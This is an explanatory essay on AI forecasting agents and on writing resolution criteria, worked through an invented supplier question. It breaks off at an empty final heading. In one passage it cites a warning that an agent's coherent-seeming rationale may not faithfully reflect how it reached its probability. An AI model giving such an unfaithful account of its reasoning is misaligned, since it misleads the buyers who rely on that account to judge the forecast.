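# Forecasts delegated to AI systems and the role of explicit resolution criteria

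## Why a single forecast cannot be checked when it is delivered

A forecast is a probability that someone gives to a stated event before the outcome is known. Governments, companies and investors pay for forecasts, and forecasting tournaments have shown that some people are reliably better at making them. Those with the best records are usually called "superforecasters". AI systems now make forecasts too. An AI forecasting agent is usually a commercial language model inside a program that has it search the web, read the results and give a probability. Several start-ups sell these forecasts. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that a forecast from one of them, FutureSearch, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, while one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. Another start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for the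 regulation of its industry and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

At those prices people will ask about almost anything, and they will tend to ask the way they would ask a colleague. Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks an AI agent whether one of her suppliers will "run into trouble". Ten minutes later she has several well-argued pages on the supplier's accounts, competitors and shipping routes, with links and a forecast of "30%" at the bottom.

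When an AI system forecasts a 30% chance of "trouble", the person who asked cannot tell whether that is a good probability. Nobody else can tell that day either, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Even once it has, a single outcome will hardly distinguish a good probability from a poor one. And because nobody wrote down what "trouble" means, she and her colleagues may never agree on what the outcome was. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

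### The outcome does not exist yet

When an AI system delivers a forecast, people can't yet compare it with the outcome, because the outcome isn't known. They can check most other work they give an AI system soon after it arrives, at least in principle, for example by running code or comparing a translation with the original.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, put this into a formula. A forecaster receives a question at time t, together with the information I available before t. The question carries a test for what counts as yes and a later date τ on which the test applies. Write Z = 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and Z = 0 if it turns out to be no. The forecast is then an estimate of

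P(Z = 1 | I), with t < τ.

The first obstacle is that the forecaster has to answer at time t, but the outcome Z has no value until the later time τ. This is as true for a human analyst as for a language model, but AI increases the number of forecasts. A firm that used to commission two a year can now commission two hundred, and none of them can be checked when it is delivered.

In a backtest, the developer asks the system about events that have already happened and tries to keep later information away from it. The start-ups do this routinely, since they can wipe a bot's memory and run it again on old questions, which is impossible with a person. Backtests are useful to developers but are weaker evidence for a buyer, because news of the outcome can leak in through search results or the model's training data. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments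 for people and bots, reviewed the papers that claimed superhuman forecasting based on backtests, and it distrusts them as proof that any bot had caught up with the best humans. Even a flawless backtest is evidence about the system and cannot check a forecast about the supplier's next twelve months, which haven't happened yet.

### One outcome is weak evidence

Suppose the buyer waits, and suppose everyone agrees on what happened. How much has she learned about the quality of the forecast?

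A buyer learns less about which forecaster is right from a single outcome than most people expect. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% probability, another gives it 60%, and the buyer considers each equally likely to be right. Her odds start even, and by Bayes' rule she multiplies them by the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to whatever then happened. If the event happens, the odds in favour of the 70% forecaster rise by a factor of 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, and her confidence in that forecaster rises from 50% to 54%. If it does not happen, the odds are multiplied by 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and her confidence falls from 50% to 43%.

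The change is even smaller when averaged over the two cases. If 70% is exactly the right probability, the event happens seven times in ten, and after a year her confidence in the better forecaster has risen by an average of only half a percentage point, to about 50.5%.

The size of the factor depends on how far apart the two forecasts are and how close they are to the ends of the scale.

| First forecast | Rival forecast | Odds for the first if the event happens | Odds for the first if it does not |
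|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | × 1.17 | × 0.75 |
| 30% | 20% | × 1.50 | × 0.88 |
| 30% | 10% | × 3.00 | × 0.78 |
| 99% | 90% | × 1.10 | × 0.10 |
| 100% | 90% | × 1.11 | × 0 |

The row with 30% and 10% could describe the invented supplier. Suppose one in ten comparable suppliers has trouble in a given year. A forecaster who does no further work would report this base rate of 10%. If the supplier has trouble, the odds that the agent's 30% was the better forecast triple, which is useful evidence. But if the agent is right, there is a 70% chance that the supplier has no trouble, and the agent then looks slightly worse than the forecaster who reported the base rate.

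The bottom two rows are the exception. A forecast near 0% or 100% stakes nearly everything on one result, and a single outcome can damage it badly. A forecaster who gave 99% to something that then fails to happen has lost nine tenths of the odds against a rival at 90%. One who gave 100% is finished, since no amount of later success multiplies zero back up. The reward for being right at the extreme is tiny by comparison. There is a real case in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026). Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, and it recalls that they held at 100% for an interest-rate cut by the Federal Reserve in September 2025, while an AI system dipped below 90% before it came round. The Fed cut. Against a forecast of 90%, that success multiplies the superforecasters' odds by 1.11. Had the Fed not cut, it would have multiplied them by zero. (Good Judgment claims a consistent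 lead over the market on Fed decisions, and a claim of that kind needs the whole series behind it.)

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance is claiming that events like it happen three times in ten. If the event happens, that doesn't contradict the claim, but people very often call the forecast wrong. They are just as quick to make the opposite mistake of calling the forecast right when the event doesn't happen, as if 30% were a cautious "no".

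In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance to a bot winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. A bot won. This result counts against the forecasters, since it multiplies the odds in their favor by 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 when they are compared with someone who had said 50%. But it doesn't refute their forecast, because events with a true chance of 15% happen about once in seven tries, and nobody can tell from this one result whether the bot's win was such an event.

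Alexander returned to this point in November in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. He lists several failures by the best human and AI forecasters, including the 5% chance they gave that summer to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics within the year. Some of the experts he talked to replied that a 95% prediction ought to fail 5% of the time, which is hard to answer when there is only one case. Alexander's complaint is serious because he finds the same underestimate of AI progress every year. Even then, the experts can argue that advances in AI are correlated, so several misses may amount to one large one.

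Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 30% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 30% should happen. A single event has a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so calibration cannot be a property of a single forecast.

### Without criteria there is no outcome to wait for

The first two obstacles assume that somebody can eventually tell whether the predicted event happened. For the invented supplier, that is far from clear. "Trouble" could mean one late shipment, which may be close to certain over a year, or insolvency, which may have a 2% chance. The 30% forecast presumably refers to something in between, but neither the buyer nor the agent has settled on what.

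Suppose the supplier delivers two weeks late in March, then apologises and catches up. The purchasing department remembers the idle production line and calls that trouble. The finance department looks at the supplier's healthy accounts and doesn't. More facts won't settle the matter, because the departments disagree about what counts as trouble. A less obvious risk is that the buyer may pick whichever reading fits the forecast, or fits her current opinion of the agent, without noticing that she has picked one.

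Forecasters deal with this by writing the test down first. Resolution is the decision, after the fact, on how a question came out, and the resolver is the person, panel or AI system that makes it. Resolution criteria are the written test, fixed in advance, for what counts as yes or no, by what date and according to which source. That source, such as a dataset or an official register, is called the resolution source. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* contrasts a poor question, "Will 2027 be especially hot?", with a better one, which asks whether a named NASA temperature dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. Two people who disagree about what "especially hot" means can both look up the ranking.

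In Xu and colleagues' formula, the resolution criterion is part of the question, and Z is undefined without it. A buyer can wait for a late outcome, but a missing criterion does more harm because the question then has no answer, however long she waits.

Exact wording does not always make a forecast checkable, either. Alexander was considering a philanthropic project against respiratory infections and knew that forecasters need precise questions, so he asked FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. After five minutes and $8 in credits, he had an answer of 7%, with a chain of reasons and 212 sources. One reason was that the United States does not routinely track colds across its population, so it might be impossible to show that the rate had halved even if it had. The question had a clear threshold and date, but there may be no source that could resolve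 it.

Alexander couldn't check the 7% against the outcome until 2040, so he compared it with other forecasts. Preseen, a rival start-up, had its AI answer the same question and got 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could share an error, especially if they drew on the same published studies. The outcome in 2040 will also do little to show which forecast is most accurate. If colds do halve, the odds in favor of 7% over 8.8% are multiplied by 0.80; if they don't, by 1.02.

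### What a buyer can inspect on delivery

A buyer can check some parts of a forecast as soon as it arrives. She can see whether the sources exist, how old they are, and whether they support what the agent concluded from them. She can also redo the arithmetic. If the agent argues that four independent things must all go right, each with a 50% chance, the combined probability is about 6%, and a headline figure of 30% needs explaining. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose writer works with Preseen and thinks well of AI forecasters, acknowledged in August 2026 that the agents sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning. Most importantly, the buyer can check whether the agent understood the question as she meant it.

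These checks catch bad forecasts but don't show that the remaining ones are good. The reasoning delivered with a forecast impresses people most, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because language models write fluently about anything. Xu and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning may not be faithful, since an agent can reach a conclusion that its preceding steps do not support. They add that this mismatch is especially hard to spot in forecasting because nobody knows the true outcome at the time. The Hindustan Times counts the explanations among the attractions of AI forecasts because they help persuade decision-makers to take the numbers seriously. They do, but they can be just as persuasive when the numbers are poor.

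Metaculus has published the prompt it gives its in-house forecasting bots. It asks the model to imagine being a professional forecaster at a job interview and to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no", one that leads to "yes", a rationale and, finally, a probability. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus ranked 65 bots that used this prompt with different language models. The best averaged 11.32 points a question and the twelfth 5.89, on a scale where zero is roughly the average of the field, and most of the rest scored lower still. Because all of these bots were instructed to weigh scenarios in the same orderly way, a buyer cannot identify a good one by the fact that its explanation does so.

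A rationale is useful when it shows where the forecast came from. Good Judgment describes a test in which the Financial Times compared forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions from an AI system, the market and human superforecasters. According to its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system relied heavily on trackers of market prices. A buyer who reads this learns that she has paid for something close to the market's opinion, which she could have looked up herself, but she can't tell from it whether the market was right.

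Evaluating a forecaster requires more than one forecast, and some bookkeeping. Resolution criteria give each question an outcome that people can agree on. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, giving a confident wrong forecast a worse score than a hesitant wrong one. A forecast log is a dated record of questions, criteria, probabilities and outcomes, in which entries are added but never removed. With all of these in place, anyone can later check forecasts that could not be checked when they were delivered. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is roughly this kind of record, made public. Its searchable table lists questions with probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, the reasoning that the companies' systems supplied, and a status for each question that changes as outcomes come in.

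### How AI forecasters compare with people

All that is known about how good AI forecasters are comes from records of this kind, and the results changed a good deal during 2026. Earlier results were poor. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews past work, including a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were systematically overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, its chief executive still ranked AI models below the platform's professional forecasters, and Metaculus projected that the models would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

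In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's own ongoing test, takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

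"Indistinguishable" here means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy, which is less than showing it. The institute tested the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute acknowledges that the main weakness is its reliance on superforecasts last collected in 2024, which it compares with today's AI systems by a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue and update in teams.

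Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a different doubt by recomputing the scores on the market questions. Entrants saw a recent market price with each question and could submit that price as their forecast. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by doing so, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A Cassi AI entry and the superforecasters came closest. This doesn't refute the parity claim, but it makes parity less impressive. The human side of the comparison also rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

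On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winner, and he estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup is a weaker test than it may seem. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, its questions run for four months at most, and a season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. While the contest was still under way, Telling the Future compared such tournament placings to exhibition results.

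A stricter comparison sets Metaculus's ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots on identical questions. The bots trailed by 20.03 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. In the spring of 2026 they trailed by 1.25 over 99 questions, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In the latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The best AI systems and the best people are therefore now about level on ordinary questions that resolve soon. In a November survey of the field, Alexander rates AI slightly higher on such questions, but considers it unproven on forecasts that depend on a decision or run over many years.

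Each of these results is an average over many forecasts. In the spring comparison, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, and the two teams' scores were nearly equal only because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. No one could have known from the final score alone whose forecast to use for a given question. The averages are also specific to the systems tested. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer season into one team, instead of only the top ten, that team lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. A buyer who has read that AI now forecasts as well as people do would still need to know how her own agent compares with those bots.

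## Choosing a question and writing its resolution criteria

### Start from the decision

The buyer who asked whether her supplier would "run into trouble" should start from her reason for asking. Suppose she has until the end of December 2026 to sign a standby contract with a second supplier for the first quarter of 2027. The contract costs $40,000. If the first supplier falls badly short and she has no standby, the production line stops and the firm loses $200,000. If the standby would prevent the whole loss, the contract is worth signing when the probability of a bad shortfall is above 40,000/200,000 = 20%.

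That sum already determines much of the question. She needs a forecast for the first quarter because that is the period the contract covers. Theforecast should be about missing parts, since a supplier that is going bankrupt but ships on time does her no harm before April. "Badly short" should mean missing more than about a tenth of the quarter's parts, because her warehouse holds enough stock to cover that much and only a larger shortfall stops the line.

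If no plausible answer could move her estimate across 20%, she would do the same thing whatever the agent reported, so she can save her money. The benefit a decision-maker can expect from learning an answer is called its "value of information". The Forecasting Research Institute analysed questions about AI in these terms in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by a former British Treasury policy adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, argues that forecasters spend weeks on definitions and much less time finding out what an organisation has to decide. It adds that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools have told the same writer that their users want help finding the right question more than they want a probability. This is one practitioner's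 experience, and the Swift Centre sells roughly this kind of help, but a buyer can test the point by asking herself what she would do differently at 10% and at 60%. If she can't say, wording the question better won't make the forecast useful to her.

### From a worry to an observable event

Next she has to replace "trouble" with events somebody could observe. The supplier might ship late, ship faulty parts, ask for payment in advance or file for insolvency. Each of these leaves a record in a ledger, a letter or a public register.

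Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* shows how specific a question should be. "Will Congress do a good job?" is too vague to resolve. "Will Congress' approval rating be above 40% on December 1, 2026?" is much better, but pollsters publish different ratings, and some publish nothing that day. The final version therefore uses the rating from the first update of the New York Times approval tracker after that date.

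The standard check at this stage is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every event and measurement, past and future, but had no judgement of her own, could answer yes or no without asking what the question means. Howard proposed it as the "clarity test" in *Decision Analysis* (1988), to help people make sure they know what they are talking about. Forecasters usually credit it to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-founded Good Judgment. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* list some questions that fail, including "Will the US decline as a world power?" and "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" The second fails because governments now seldom declare war and instead talk of police actions or special military operations.

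The test works because the clairvoyant can't make judgements. She can foresee the late delivery in March, but she can't say whether it is "trouble", because that isn't another fact about the future.

Besides passing the clairvoyant test, a usable question needs an answer that an ordinary person with limited time can find. A clairvoyant could answer Scott Alexander's question about colds in 2040, but no statistician could if nobody is counting them. Metaculus rejects questions that its administrators would need more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work.

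### Easy questions, important questions and clusters

Questions that are easy to resolve tend to be about small things. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether the Eurozone is stable or what Putin intends, but a tournament can't score forecasts on those questions. It can score forecasts of the yield on Spanish bonds, though a minister may fairly object that the yield is a poor guide to the future of the Eurozone. Tetlock mentioned that critics compare this to a drunk looking for his keys under the street lamp because that is where the light is. AI increases the temptation to ask whatever is easiest to resolve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier attempts to generate questions automatically relied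 on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited their usefulness.

Tetlock's remedy is the question cluster, a set of narrow questions that each bear on the broad one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, he would ask about things such as clashes with Japan around the disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending. Metaculus takes the same approach to the decline of the United States, with questions on whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the top reserve currency, and whether public debt will rise above 200% of GDP.

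To combine the answers, Tetlock suggests that the buyer ask how likely each event would be if one view were right, and how likely if the rival view were. Suppose she gives a 10% probability to the supplier's business being in serious decline. She judges that, compared with a healthy business, a declining one is four times as likely to fall short on deliveries, three times as likely to request payment in advance, and twice as likely to file its annual accounts late. If all three events happen, and each is independent of the others given the state of the business, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, which raises her probability to 73%.

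The result depends heavily on the assumption that the three events are independent. A warehouse fire could cause all three at a healthy firm. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, she should multiply by something nearer 4, which raises her estimate only to 31%. When Tetlock presented the idea, the political scientist Margaret Levi raised a related objection, that several moves by China might each have a local explanation and not add up to aggression. Tetlock agreed that they needn't, and claimed only that the answers tip the debate one way or the other.

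Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, makes a stronger claim for clusters in Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. He writes that aggregating the probabilities yields a comprehensive forecast on the strategic question, but he doesn't say how to aggregate them. His examples are still useful for a company. "What will market conditions look like after the pandemic?" is too broad, while a question about the average American tariff on Chinese imports on a given day is precise but may not matter to anyone in particular. To value Amazon, he would add questions about a regulatory crackdown and labour relations, which the usual financial models leave out.

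*Types of specification problems in forecasting*, which Gil wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, points out that the extra questions in a cluster leave forecasters less attention for each one. An AI agent can forecast the extra questions for a few dollars each, but somebody still has to write and resolve them. Resolving twenty questions at Metaculus's figure of 15 minutes each would take five hours.

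### The parts of the criteria

After choosing an event, the buyer writes its resolution criteria. A full set covers the event, the threshold and its unit, the time window, the resolution source, a fallback, the edge cases and the person who will decide the outcome.

If the buyer leaves the event undefined, people who agree on every fact can still disagree on the answer. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for its customers, gives the example of asking whether Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, will "expand to London". "Expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. Events that consist of someone making a statement are especially hard to define. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, which moderators use before a question opens, gives the example of when the losing candidate in the 2020 American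 presidential election would concede. Politicians under pressure choose soft words, so readers end up arguing however broadly the writer defines "concede". Formal terms are safer, so "files for insolvency" is a better event for the buyer to ask about than "admits to financial difficulties".

A threshold needs a unit and a rule for rounding. Without a rounding rule, it is unclear whether the supplier has delivered fewer than 90% of the parts if it delivers 89.6%. A difference between two percentages can also be read in two ways. In one of its contract templates, Kalshi explains that the difference between returns of 12.5% and 5% is 7.5 percentage points, because a reader might otherwise calculate that the larger return is 150% higher. Metaculus generally wants questions about prices ten or more years away to adjust for inflation.

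The threshold should also fall where the answer is in doubt. *Best practices for question writing*, a list of common failures, includes a question with an obvious answer: whether global investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion. It also contrasts automating 100% of jobs with automating 99.999%. A few odd jobs that are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons could put those two dates far apart.

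A question without a deadline can resolve yes but never no, because the event could still happen. Metaculus asks for absolute dates with a time zone, so that someone reading the question ten years later doesn't have to work out what "the next five years" meant. Prepositions also need care. Kalshi specifies that "between" two dates includes both, while "before" and "after" a date exclude it.

The criteria also have to name a source. Without one, each side can use its own figures, and a badly chosen source can resolve the question contrary to the facts. Gil recalls a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile, which required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched, the department declined to comment, and the contract resolved no. The writer should therefore decide whether to forecast the true answer or the source's announcement, such as when the World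 Health Organization would declare the end of the COVID-19 pandemic. Metaculus assumes a question is about the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise, and asks for alternative sources for questions about the true answer.

The fallback covers sources that close, change their methods or publish late. Without one, a good question may have to be annulled, meaning withdrawn without a score. Kalshi reserves the right to name a new source if the original becomes unreliable. It can also wait to determine the result until the data exist, and if that fails, it divides the payout in a way it considers fair. An exchange needs these powers because people's money is tied up in the contract. A firm can manage with one alternative source and an instruction to annul the question if that source also fails.

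Edge cases are situations in which the criteria only partly apply. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question that resolves yes if a journal article finds automated speech recognition better than human transcribers. An article might find this for business meetings and the reverse for most other speech. The list calls this underspecification. Every word in the question may be clear, but the writer hasn't said how it resolves in a plausible case. Metaculus also advises writers to think about how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. Writers can't list such cases, but they can include a general rule, for example that the resolver follows the literal text and annuls the question where the text gives no answer.

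The last thing to settle is who resolves the question. If nobody is named, the decision falls to whoever cares most about the answer, and that person is seldom neutral. Metaculus has its own administrators or an external third party decide, and doesn't let authors resolve their own questions. Gil notes that looser criteria give a dishonest resolver more room to profit from the decision. Within a company the temptation is usually weaker, but a manager who recommended the supplier still shouldn't decide whether it failed.

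### The date of the event and the date of the report

Many arguments about deadlines come from confusing the day something happens with the day somebody reports it. Suppose a supplier files for insolvency on 30 March 2027 and the public register shows the filing on 6 April. A question that asks whether the supplier will "become insolvent by 31 March according to the register" could then resolve either way. The buyer should write two dates, so that the question resolves yes if the supplier files on or before 31 March, according to the register as it stands on 30 April. The second date has to be late enough for the register to show any filing made by the first.

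Agencies revise their statistics, which further complicates resolution. In one template, Kalshi uses the figure the source agency shows at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the expiration date, and in another it ignores revisions after expiration. Either the first published figure or a later revision can be sensible, but the forecaster has to know which one applies, especially when the expected value is close to the threshold.

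Metaculus also sets a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast. For a scheduled event, such as a data release, forecasting closes just before the event. For an event at an unknown time, such as a rocket launch that may or may not succeed, the question writer can state that the question closes retroactively, at some time before the launch. Otherwise, a forecaster could watch the launch succeed and then enter 99%.

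### Yes for the wrong reason

A question with clear criteria can still resolve yes for reasons unrelated to the concern that prompted it. *Best practices for question writing* calls these spurious resolutions. One of its examples is a real Good Judgment Project question on whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill someone. Its writer was thinking of a naval clash between rival states, but a fatal accident in which a battleship ran over a fishing boat would also have counted. Another example asks whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory. It would resolve yes if the United States took over Ford to protect car manufacturing, because Ford has a self-driving research division.

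A related failure, the "trivial pathway", is easier to miss. The event means what the writer intended, but its probability depends mostly on something uninteresting. A forecaster researching when an AI will beat people at Angry Birds may find that hardly anyone enters the annual competition. The answer then depends much more on whether a competent team makes the effort than on how hard the game is for AI.

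The buyer can look for both failures by asking how her question could resolve yes when the event she worries about hasn't happened, and how it could resolve no when it has. If Y is a yes resolution and E is that event, a good question makes P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) both close to 1. She won't be able to calculate these probabilities, but if she can easily think of two or three ways the question could fail in either direction, the draft needs more work.

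### The supplier question in full

Here is how the invented question might develop. The buyer's first draft is:

> Will the supplier file for insolvency by 31 March 2027?

The question of whether the supplier will become insolvent passes the clairvoyance test, it has an official source, and anyone could resolve it in five minutes. But suppose the supplier stays solvent, wins a large new customer, serves that customer first and sends the buyer only 60% of her parts. The production line stops and the firm loses $200,000, yet the question resolves no, because the buyer asked about something easy to check instead of whether her parts would arrive.

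Her second draft is about deliveries:

> Will the supplier deliver less than 90% of our order in the first quarter of 2027?

This is much closer to her worry, and most people would stop here. Suppose she has ordered 10,000 units for the quarter. The supplier delivers 9,200 of them by 31 March, and on 6 April her inspectors reject 600 as faulty. The purchasing department answers no because the supplier delivered 92% of the order. The production manager agrees on all the numbers but answers yes, because the factory can use only 8,600 units, or 86%.

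The version she adopts is:

> Will fewer than 90% of the units ordered for delivery between 1 January and 31 March 2027 be booked as accepted in the buyer's goods-received ledger by 10 April 2027?

In the case above, the question resolves yes, at 86%. The event is now an entry in a ledger, so it occurs on the date it is recorded, and the extra ten days give the inspectors time to work. Most of the remaining detail belongs in the fine print.

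| Part | What the buyer writes |
|---|---|
| Event | The goods-received ledger shows fewer than 90% of the units due as accepted. |
| Units due | The 10,000 units on the attached list of purchase orders, as it stood on 15 December 2026, with delivery dates from 1 January to 31 March 2027, both included. |
| Threshold | No rounding. With all 10,000 units still due, 8,999 accepted is a yes and 9,000 is a no. |
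| Time window | Acceptance entries made up to 23:59 UTC on 10 April 2027. Later corrections do not count. |
| Resolution source | The ledger, exported on Monday 12 April 2027. |
| Fallback | If the ledger is unavailable, or the receiving office makes no entries on more than two working days from 1 to 9 April, the resolver counts the acceptance notes that inspectors signed by the same deadline. If these are missing too, the resolver annuls the question. |
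| Edge cases | If the buyer's firm cancels or postpones an order for its own reasons, those units leave both counts. If the supplier asks for the postponement, they stay in. A replacement for a rejected unit counts once. |
| Resolver | The financial controller or, in her absence, her deputy. Nobody in purchasing resolves the question. |

Each of these lines prevents a particular problem. The buyer fixes the list of orders because her colleagues will place more during the quarter, and a rush order in late March would change the total. 10 April 2027 is a Saturday, so if the receiving office doesn't work at weekends, its last entries will date from the Friday. A staff shortage that week could then push the recorded count below 90% even if every part were in the warehouse. The fallback is there to prevent the question from resolving yes for such a trivial reason. The controller should be able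 to do the sum in well under 15 minutes.

The question can still miss a delay that stops the line. If the supplier sends nothing until April and then delivers all 10,000 units in time for the inspectors to accept them by the 10th, the answer is no, even though the line has been idle for weeks. The buyer could shorten the window, but then bookkeeping delays alone would count as failures. Adding a second question is better. If 3,300 of the units are due in January and her stock covers 1,000, she can also ask whether the ledger will show fewer than 2,300 of the January units as accepted by 10 February. The two questions form a small cluster and use the same ledger and resolver.

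### The forecaster needs the exact words

When the buyer changes the wording, she changes the event, and so the right probability changes too. Some of these changes have a predictable direction. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, a study of prediction markets, treat each question as the set of outcomes in which it resolves yes. If every outcome that gives a yes to question A also gives a yes to question B, then

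P(A) ≤ P(B).

If the supplier delivers fewer than 80% of the units, it has also delivered fewer than 90%, so the 80% question can't have the higher probability. An earlier deadline usually lowers the probability of a yes for the same reason. In the supplier question it raises the probability, because "yes" means too few units have arrived, and fewer will have arrived by 31 March than by 10 April. Someone tidying up the dates can easily mistake the direction of this effect.

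The choice of source affects the probability as well. If yes requires both an event and a confirmation of it, then

P(yes) = P(event) × P(confirmation | event).

With a 60% chance of a missile launch and a 50% chance that the Pentagon would confirm one, the right forecast is 30%. A forecaster who received only the headline "Will North Korea launch a missile?" would answer 60% and would be right about the wrong question. (The numbers are invented.)

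Even careful readers can overlook such differences. Gebele and Matthes matched over 100,000 events from ten prediction markets, using language models to compare the rules and a person to check samples. Both the models and the person treated two questions about the day's highest temperature in New York as the same. Kalshi's question used the reading from Central Park, while Polymarket's used the reading from LaGuardia Airport, which often differs. This was the only such error they found among the pairs they had labelled equivalent, so it may not happen often. But a buyer who summarised either question as "New York's high tomorrow" would have left out where the temperature is measured, the one detail that distinguishes them.

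For these reasons the AI system should receive the criteria verbatim, including the fine print. FutureSearch gives customers this instruction and claims that paraphrased fine print is the most common bad reason for a forecast to disagree with a market. It publishes no count to support that claim, but its example shows how a paraphrase can change the question. The original question is whether a law giving the American road-safety regulator authority over automated driving will be signed by 31 January 2027, and the criteria exclude executive orders, agency rulemaking and state laws. If someone shortens this to "Will the US regulate self-driving cars by the end of January?", any of those three could count.

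Researchers who test AI forecasters also give them the resolution criteria. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as an event together with its resolution criteria and a list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The prompt in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes the criteria and the fine print, then asks the model to reread the question with attention to dates and exact numbers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses a version of the Metaculus prompt that also tells the model the criteria "have not yet been satisfied", which anyone reusing the prompt should first verify.

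A customer can easily test the criteria by reading the agent's rationale, as FutureSearch advises, to see what the agent spent its effort on. If the agent argued about what "accepted" means, the customer should fix the wording and ask again before using the probability.

### The objection that tight criteria measure the wrong thing

Someone in the buyer's firm could reasonably object that she began with a serious concern about a supplier and ended up forecasting a column in a ledger. Gil calls a question "misaligned" when its wording departs from its intent, and a question can be misaligned even if its criteria are well written. The problem gets worse if the supplier's or purchasing manager's bonus depends on the 90% figure, because someone might then find a way to get parts accepted that the factory can't really use.

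Gil suggests that some ambiguity can help when the writer can't find a precise measure that fits, because a trusted person can then resolve the question according to its spirit. But the forecaster then has to predict that person's opinion as well as the supplier's deliveries, and the user can't tell how much of a 30% forecast comes from each.

Tetlock described a tidier version, proposed by the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec. Alongside the narrow questions about Russia, forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts would conclude at the end of 2016 that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. Nobody has to define aggression, since the panel's verdict is an observable event. The buyer could likewise name the production manager, the controller and the head of logistics, and have the agent forecast whether at least two of them, asked on 12 April 2027 and without conferring, will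 answer yes to "Did this supplier cause us serious trouble last quarter?" The clairvoyant could tell her whether they will, without needing a definition of "serious trouble". If this forecast differs from the ledger forecast, the difference is worth investigating, since it suggests that the agent expects either trouble that won't appear in the ledger or a shortfall that the managers won't consider serious.

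She shouldn't rely on the panel alone. Three managers who know that she paid for a standby contract may judge the supplier more kindly or harshly as a result, and next year's panel may interpret "serious" differently. The ledger question will mean the same thing next year, which she needs to compare forecasts over time.

The former Treasury adviser complains that forecasters chase small gains in accuracy, while the real benefit comes when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 points apart. That may well be right about meetings, but if one person is forecasting late deliveries and the other bankruptcy, their forecasts can differ by 40 points even when they agree completely about the supplier.

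## Having an AI system write the questions

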